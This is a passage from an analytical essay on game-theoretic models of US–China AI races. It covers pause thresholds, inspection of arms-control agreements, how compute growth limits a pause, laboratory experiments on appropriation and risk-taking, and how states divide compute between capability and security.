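C ≥ sW(e^b − 1) / (2(1 − s)) − 1

Here b is (1 − s)/σ, the advantage gained by racing, and σ measures how uncertain the outcome of the race is. The formulas give these thresholds for C:

| Two equal states | Racing is the only equilibrium below | Pausing is the only equilibrium above |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all (W = 1), σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
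| Winner takes all, σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Safe loser keeps 30% (W = 0.7), σ = 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Between the two thresholds, the states may both pause or both race, depending on what each expects the other to do. But suppose one state is clearly ahead and would win 80% of the time when both made the same choice. With W at 1 and σ at 0.1, both race until C is about 2.9, and both pause once it exceeds about 3.1. Between those values, the leader pauses while the laggard races. Unequal states must therefore fear catastrophe more before a pause is possible, but they are less likely to race only out of mistrust.

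These thresholds are probably too low for a real moratorium. In the model, somebody gains superintelligence even when both states pause, and neither state loses anything by waiting. In a real one, a government that expected large benefits from AI would have to give them up for years. The model also leaves out secret cheating.

The two models therefore differ on whether fear alone can rule out a race, as well as on the size of the danger. Enough fear can rule one out if the winner's own care determines the danger, but not if any country's haste endangers everyone equally, as in RAND's model.

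Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, find three similar regions in a model of two profit-maximising firms. They think the model might also apply to the United States and China. Pacing in this model means holding capability back so that safety can keep up. Among the equilibria they mainly study, only racing is possible when the risk of disaster is low, both racing and pacing are possible when it is intermediate, and only pacing is possible when it is high.

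Suppose that racing would raise both firms' profits by 20% a year and that safety advances half as fast as capability does in a race. Under the model's formula, two equal firms whose capability starts level with safety do better if both pace, provided that racing would bring an effective disaster risk above 10% a year. Each firm may still be tempted to break away, especially if it can hide its progress for longer.

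### What inspectors need to see

Under grim trigger with δ at 0.9, inspectors don't have to catch every cheater immediately. If cheating yields nearly 200 a period until they find it, a 22% chance of detection each period is enough to deter it. But inspections that thorough may also reveal where a state is weak. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2020) identifies this as the main obstacle to arms control. An agreement needs enough transparency to show that a state is complying, but too much would endanger that state. In the example, if even inspections with a 15% chance of detection revealed enough for a rival to plan a successful attack, no level of inspection would both deter cheating and keep the inspected state safe.

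Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that this trade-off is mild for superintelligence. A superintelligence project would need enormous data centres, which satellites can already see. States could keep training sites separate from the computers that run military AI, so that inspectors would learn less about their forces. Because an unfinished superintelligence isn't yet part of the economy or the armed forces, inspecting the project would expose fewer other secrets.

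They also think that the inspections needn't be very good. In their view, the assumptions that make a race seem necessary also make it dangerous. An AI that could overcome a rival's nuclear deterrent would give the rival a reason to attack before it was finished. It would also be disastrous if its makers lost control of it, and it could let a few people seize power at home. States that understood this would prefer mutual restraint to winning a race. In their example, each state gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 2 and its rival gets 0. (The printed table reverses the last two payoffs if the row player's payoff comes first, as is usual.) With these payoffs, a state should cooperate if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will. If racing alone gave 9, the chance would have to be above one half, and if it gave more than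 10, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma.

The argument that exposure would be mild is weaker than the argument for wanting an agreement. Satellites can't show what a data centre is for, and Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that training spread over many sites would be harder to control. Their argument also implies that rivals might want to attack these sites, so details of the sites' defences would be valuable secrets. Even if they are right, the agreement would cover only superintelligence projects, leaving out most security compute, such as that used for cyber defence or intelligence. They think arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed because its civilian and military uses are so hard to tell apart.

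### Why growing compute puts a clock on an agreement

Suppose a secret breakout takes 1,200 units of compute working for one month. A state with 100 units needs a year for the breakout. If its stock grows to 400 units while it complies with an agreement, it needs only three months, and its rival has a quarter of the time to notice and respond.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, builds this effect into a model of two countries that pause capability research but continue safety research. It extends the model of competing laboratories to rival states. The follower is six months behind the leader. If the leader stopped alone, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, because it gets 81% of its initial progress from ideas that spread from the leader, and that source dries up as the gap closes. For a follower whose own research advances at a constant speed a, the catch-up time is

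ln(1 + fG/a) / f

where G is the gap in capability and f is the fraction of it that spreading ideas close each month.

During the pause, the gap stays the same but compute doubles every six months. This growth shortens the catch-up time less than in the simple example, because four times the research compute only doubles the speed of research, and extra chips don't make ideas spread faster. The catch-up time still falls by more than half in two years.

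Each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1 if both race. A country that breaks out gets 3.2 if its rival doesn't respond in time, leaving the rival with 0.6. If monitors discover the breakout in time, the rival restarts its own programme and both get the race payoff of 1. The monitors need at least a 32% chance of doing so to make cheating unprofitable. If they make λ findings a month on average and the rival has w months to respond, the requirement is

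λ ≥ 0.383/w

Each country loses 27λ to monitoring, and neither will accept a loss larger than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating, so λ can't exceed 0.056. Both conditions can hold only if w is at least 6.9 months.

| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Monitoring needed (λ) | Payoff after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
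| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

At the start, monitoring each other uses up 57% of what the countries gain by cooperating instead of racing. That share rises to 97% by month 18, and the agreement stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months.

Halving the cost of monitoring keeps the agreement worthwhile until month 31.8, when too little of the planned three-year pause remains for a cheater to catch up before the leader restarts. Doubling the cost prevents the agreement from starting. The agreement ends earlier, in month 10.9, if the leader needs two months to restart its programme after a warning, or if compute doubles every three months instead of six. A commitment by the countries to equal safety research makes cooperation more valuable and, in Gan's example, extends the agreement to month 25.5.

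Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, would have the United States and China pause for five years. That is much longer than the agreement lasts under any of these settings, although Gan's dates depend on payoffs and monitoring costs chosen for illustration. The model takes the growth of compute as given. If the countries also agreed to stop adding chips, the catch-up time would stay at 12 months and compute growth would no longer end the agreement, but they would give up the civilian uses of the chips they would have added.

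Slowing the spread of ideas would also help. If the leader halved the rate at which its ideas reached the follower, the initial catch-up time would rise from 12 to 14.9 months. Guarding research takes security compute, so cutting all security compute during a pause could shorten the pause.

### Doubts about the clock

With the minimum monitoring needed to deter a breakout, a country that attempted one anyway would still succeed 68% of the time. A government that feared for its survival might not accept that risk, even if cheating looked unprofitable on average. Reducing the chance of success to 10% would take more than three times as much monitoring as either country would find worthwhile, even at the start. Gan also counts only the resources that monitoring uses, not the danger that it would expose secrets.

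The model treats being overtaken during the pause as a decisive loss, but the follower's lead would not last. A follower that broke out at the start would pass the leader. However, once the leader restarted on schedule, its much faster research would still make it the first to develop AI that outperforms top human experts in every field. How soon the follower could overtake the leader therefore matters only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because a country could use it for a successful attack.

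The threat to restart may not be credible either. The payoffs above assume a 40% chance of catastrophe if both countries race. The AI Futures scenario that Gan uses for the rest of the model implies about 80%, and at that level the leader would rather keep waiting than join a race. No amount of monitoring could then deter a breakout. Safety research during the pause makes a race less dangerous, so the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months, but the agreement is worthwhile only until month 10.4. It is unclear how the countries would keep to the agreement for the first six months.

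The benefits of a pause also depend on whether, when the pause ends, the first country to finish can remove the danger from the other's AI. If it can, a 24-month pause reduces the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 7%. If it can't, the chance is still 79%.

### Equal rivals

A follower with as much compute as the leader doesn't have to rely on the leader's ideas. If it is six months behind, it can catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it requires about 2.7 times as much monitoring. The agreement can't start at Gan's baseline cost, but it can at half that cost, because the countries then need only 3.45 months to respond.

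Countries with equal capability have no gap to close, so a cheater takes the lead as soon as it starts cheating. An agreement is therefore possible only if a small lead isn't decisive. If a cheater must make as much progress as a full-speed programme makes in its first six months to gain a decisive lead, the agreement never starts. If it must make 12 months' worth, the agreement lasts until month 12.4.

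Gan's main example may be too optimistic about an agreement between the United States and China. In it, the follower's own research is only as fast as 1.7% of the leader's compute would allow, but China is estimated to have about 6–14% as much compute as the United States (ratios of 16 to 1 and 7 to 1). If both countries used compute equally well, interpolating between Gan's results suggests that the agreement would end around month 9 at 16 to 1 and month 4 at 7 to 1. These are rough illustrations, but they suggest that chip controls could prolong a pause by keeping the follower's own research slow.

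A leader could also persuade a laggard to stay out of the most dangerous research by sharing some of its discoveries, as in Stafford and Trager's model. They compare this to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which promised civilian nuclear technology to countries that gave up nuclear weapons. Cash works less well than shared knowledge because the leader would stop paying once the laggard had fallen too far behind to resume the race. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to threaten to resume it, which gives the leader a reason to keep its word. The bargain can hold even if monitoring is imperfect.

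But when the rewards for winning are high, this bargain works only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. A leader that used chip controls to prolong a pause could therefore weaken its rival so much that the leader no longer had any reason to share.

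## Do the assumptions and predictions hold up against evidence?

The models predict how two states will split their compute if the payoffs are as assumed and each state responds to them sensibly. Economists have tested the second assumption in laboratories by paying people to divide a budget between producing and taking. They set how decisive the contest was and how much was open to dispute, so we can't learn from these experiments what either would be between real states.

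### Do people divide resources as the models predict?

*Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?* (Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith, 1998) reports 24 experiments with 279 people that tested the paradox of power, the claim that poorer rivals tend to gain on richer ones. Participants played in pairs, and each divided an endowment between production, which raised the pair's joint income, and appropriation, which determined how the two shared it. This is the basic guns-and-butter game with money in place of compute.

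Participants' choices were much closer to the Nash equilibrium than to the split that would have maximised joint income. *Anarchy in the Laboratory (and the Role of the State)* (Duffy and Kim, 2003) also reports that participants in the same experiments produced less when the rules made appropriation more effective, as the guns-and-butter model predicts for a higher m. Under some versions of the contest, incomes were also more equal than endowments, which fits Hirshleifer's view that the richer side pulls ahead only when conflict is decisive enough. But the participants were individuals, and a government also has to settle disputes among its own ministries and companies.

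Carter and Anderton (2001), in *An experimental test of a predator–prey model of appropriation*, separated attack from defence. The defender first divided its resources between production and defence. The attacker saw this choice and then decided how much to put into predation. The model predicts that as attack becomes more effective, predation will go from zero to full and then fall back to partial. The fall may occur because a very effective attacker needs only some of its resources to take what it wants. Participants' choices converged on these predictions over eight periods, mostly in the first few. This gives some support to the idea, which Bressler and colleagues derive from a different model, that arming can fall when attack becomes very easy.

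### A group with and without a leader

Duffy and Kim studied larger groups. In each of three sessions, ten Pittsburgh undergraduates played 30 rounds. Every round, each player chose to be a producer or a predator (the instructions called the roles "Type A" and "Type B"), and producers also chose how much of their time to spend on defence. Three more sessions added an eleventh player as leader. The leader announced one level of defence for all producers before the others chose their roles, and earned the same as a producer.

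In this game, a predator earns z/D times as much as a producer. D is the time producers spend on defence divided by the time they spend on production, and z measures how effective predation is. Duffy and Kim set z at 3.4. If producers spend 70% of their time on defence, D is 2.3 and predation pays better. If they spend 80%, D is 4 and production pays better. Players could choose defence only in steps of 10%, so a leader should choose 80%, and then nobody should become a predator. Without a leader, the equilibrium has seven predators and three producers who spend 70% of their time on defence.

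| | Predicted | Observed in the last 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Producers' time spent on defence, no leader | 70% | 56% |
| Predators out of ten, no leader | 7 | 7.5 |
| Producers' time spent on defence, with a leader | 80% | 79% |
| Predators out of ten, with a leader | 0 | 0.6 |

Producers spent an average of 56% of their time on defence across the three sessions without a leader, but the share was 70% and 68% in two sessions and 29% in the third. In two rounds of that third session, all ten players chose predation, so they produced nothing.

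A state's security compute can be used for both attack and defence, so the closest equivalent to its security share is the share of the whole group's time spent on either. In the equilibrium without a leader, this share is 91%. The observed shares, calculated from the session averages, were about 91%, 89% and 90%. The model therefore predicted the total well even where it got defence badly wrong. The test is not very demanding, though, because seven predators already account for 70% of the group's time.

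With a leader, the predicted total falls to 80%, and the observed total was about the same. Equilibrium earnings rise from an average of $0.54 a round to $1.20. If nobody attacked or defended, everyone would earn $6, but a single predator among nine undefended producers would then take $54. No group came close to disarming. After finding that 80% worked, the leaders tried lowering defence to 70% on eight occasions, hoping that everyone would keep producing, but each time between four and eight of the ten players chose predation.

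Duffy and Kim conclude that a government helps by stopping producers from free-riding on one another's defence. Their experiment doesn't really test this, because all producers received the same payoff, based on their average level of defence, so nobody could gain by defending less than the others. The government more likely helped by fixing one level of defence and announcing it before anyone could attack. That supports the earlier prediction that a state can discourage attack by visibly committing to defence, although a state can later reallocate its compute, whereas the government in the experiment couldn't change its choice.

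### What repetition changes

In most of these experiments, practice from repeated play moved people towards the equilibrium. In Duffy and Kim's experiment, every session except the one with very little defence ended closer to the prediction than it began.

Repetition also lets two players learn about each other. In the experiments by Durham and colleagues, some participants kept the same partner and others changed partners every round. Choices drifted from the Nash equilibrium towards cooperation, more strongly among fixed partners and by the sixteenth round. Partners also tended to deviate from the equilibrium in the same direction. Durham and colleagues suggest the players were learning to cooperate, although most behaviour remained uncooperative.

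The United States and China are more like fixed partners than like strangers who meet once, so the single-round model may overstate how much they would arm. Lacomba, Lagos and colleagues found a larger effect in an experiment on the Hirshleifer–Skaperdas game itself, where repeated interaction considerably reduced the effort players put into appropriation because some groups stopped fighting altogether. Many of these groups stopped only after substantial conflict, and peace required costly signals. Students in an experiment can recover from a few bad rounds while they learn to trust each other, but for states those rounds could include attacks on data centres.

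The same researchers found that arming could also fall without repetition if losers could destroy resources before the winner took them. In the guns-and-butter model, this amounts to a lower contestable share. A state that could erase its AI models or disable its chips before a rival seized them would give the rival less reason to try.

Some laboratory evidence also supports the opposite effect, in which patience encourages fighting because today's winner becomes stronger tomorrow. McBride and Skaperdas (2009) tested a model of this kind, and their participants' behaviour largely fitted it.

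### Does falling behind make people less careful?

The experiments so far provide no evidence about safety. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) studied 338 people who played as companies in two-player races. In each round, players chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps and had a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player in front at the end received 100 units of experimental money, or 50 if the race was tied.

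A player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the fraction of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. Over a race of average length, two players who always chose safe development could expect 59 units each. Two who always chose unsafe development could expect 61 each if the maximum risk was 10%, 27 if it was 60% and 7 if it was 90%.

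Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but they found no measurable difference. People's attitudes to risk, measured in a separate task, did not predict their choices either. The researchers added a 10% version only after seeing how people behaved in the first two. The test statistics and regressions show that unsafe choices were more common at 10% than at either higher level, although one figure caption gives the reverse.

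The paper's title claims more than the evidence supports. The finding it states comes from exploratory analysis. When both players had just chosen safe development, a player's odds of choosing unsafe development were about 34% higher for each step they were behind. This result is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant when the analysis leaves out players' first-round choices (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen unsafe development, the estimates are in the opposite direction.

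The rival's last move predicted a player's choice more reliably. If the rival had just chosen unsafe development, a player's odds of doing the same were 1.8 to 2.4 times as high, depending on the analysis. But every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show how people would behave without competition. In addition, a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas many models of AI races assume a disaster that harms everyone. At most, the results weakly support Stafford and colleagues' prediction that a state that has fallen behind will gamble.

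### Does a state control the split?

The models assume that one government decides how its country's compute is used. In practice, private companies make most of these decisions.

Governments have some power over AI companies, but it falls short of setting how they split compute between capability and security from day to day. The Defense Production Act lets the American president require companies to put defence orders ahead of other orders. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations to support the state's intelligence work. Both governments also influence which chips companies can get, through export licences and import limits.

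Companies also have a lot of freedom in how they manage risks. The International AI Safety Report 2026 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes most risk management initiatives as voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to require some practices by law. It counts 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025.

Companies would probably buy too little of any protection that they share. As an illustration, suppose two equal countries each have N equal companies. All of a country's security compute protects all of its companies, and each company keeps the fraction of its output given by the ratio formula with m = 1. The companies gain nothing from what their country takes abroad. In equilibrium, the security share is

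g/R = 1/(1 + 2N)

A single company would put 33% of its compute into security. Five companies would put in only 9%, because each gives up the compute it contributes but gets a fifth of the benefit. This underinvestment disappears if security protects only the company that invests in it, which is mostly true of protecting a company's model weights.

If both governments had weak control over their companies, the effect would be like that of the earlier agreement to hold security compute at 10 units, which left both states better off. If only one government is unable to direct more than 10 units to security, its country gets 35 and the rival gets 121, the same as when the rival breaks that agreement. These payoffs don't change if the limited country has 120 units of compute and its rival has 80. A government that could easily direct its companies might therefore overcome a large disadvantage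 in chips.

A government can also rent compute rather than order companies to provide it. The limits on security compute are then the government's budget and how quickly it can sign contracts and move sensitive work onto rented machines. Private ownership probably limits security compute more in a sudden crisis than over several years.

### Does security use compute?

Some security work needs compute, such as using AI to search a state's software for flaws, monitor its networks for intruders, or analyse intelligence for its armed forces. Bengio and colleagues report, citing analyses by AI companies, that attackers, including groups associated with states, already use AI tools in cyber operations. They also report that AI models do better on complex problems, including software engineering, when they can use more computing power before answering. If this also applies to finding security flaws,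 extra compute would make a search more thorough. That is an inference, and it doesn't show how much protection another thousand chips would add.

Other security work needs hardly any compute. Vetting staff, guarding buildings and keeping sensitive computers off the internet mainly take people, money and time. One way to include these resources in the model is to let

Security strength = g^ε × w^(1 − ε)

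where w stands for the staff, buildings and equipment used for security, and ε measures how much compute contributes. If the two states have equal amounts of w, the security share becomes

g/R = mε/(1 + mε)

With m = 1, the share of compute going to security is 50% if compute is all that matters. It falls to 33% if ε is 0.5 and 17% if ε is 0.2. A state could therefore have a large security budget and still give security a small share of its compute. This extension, like the one for companies, is illustrative.

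Delay is harder to classify. Suppose a developer shuts down half its compute for four weeks while it fixes a security weakness. It loses almost 4% of its compute for the year, but the idle chips did no security work, so they wouldn't count towards g. The loss would be smaller if the developer could use the chips to serve customers in the meantime. Stricter access rules can also reduce research without counting towards g. If they make every research job take 5% longer, the developer gets almost 5% less research from the same chips.

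The equation R = k + g leaves out these losses. A state that protects itself mainly by working more slowly would appear to have a low security share, even if security greatly reduced its output. We would need to add idle and lost computing time to g to measure all the compute the state gives up for security.

### Can anyone observe the split?

The available figures divide compute by stage of development rather than by purpose. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, of which about $5 billion went to research and development, including training, and about $2 billion to running models for users. Less than half of the research and development money paid for the final training runs of released models. These figures are old by industry standards, cover one company and measure spending rather than chip-hours.

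More recent figures of the same kind still wouldn't show the security share, because training a model to detect intruders counts as research and running it for a government agency counts as serving users. If, purely for illustration, security accounted for 2% to 10% of research compute and 5% to 20% of the compute that serves users, the overall security share under OpenAI's 2024 split could be anywhere from about 3% to 13%.

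No public data series appears to isolate security compute for any developer or country. The shares in Gan's model of racing laboratories are assumptions, so they can't substitute for that data. Governments have good reason to keep the figure secret, since it could help a rival judge how well prepared they are.

### How the prediction changes when an assumption fails

The basic model predicts a security share of 50% when m = 1. Most of the ways its assumptions are likely to fail would lower that figure, which may help explain why the prediction seems so high compared with actual military budgets. The directions in the table come from the illustrative models, and each row changes one assumption and keeps the others.

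| Assumption | Evidence | Predicted security share if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| States respond to payoffs as the model predicts | Individuals in laboratories mostly come close, but one group defended far too little | Could rise or fall |
| The states meet only once | Some fixed partners learn to cooperate in laboratories | Falls if they learn restraint; rises if winning today brings power tomorrow |
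| A rival can take or deny all output | Unlikely, but nobody has measured the contestable share | Falls |
| Only compute protects a state | False, since states have guards, isolated networks and armies | Falls, possibly to zero |
| Capability compute gives no protection | Doubtful for general-purpose AI, but the size of the overlap is unknown | Falls; rises if capability makes a state more exposed |
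| Each unit of capability compute adds the same output | Doubtful, since AI performance seems to follow a power law in compute | Rises if returns diminish |
| There are only two rivals | A simplification, though the United States and China have most of the compute | Rises with more rivals |
| The government controls the split | Mostly false in peacetime, since companies own most American compute | Falls if companies free-ride on shared protection |
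| Each state knows how much security compute its rival has | Doubtful, since no public series isolates it | Rises if each assumes that its rival has somewhat more than it does |
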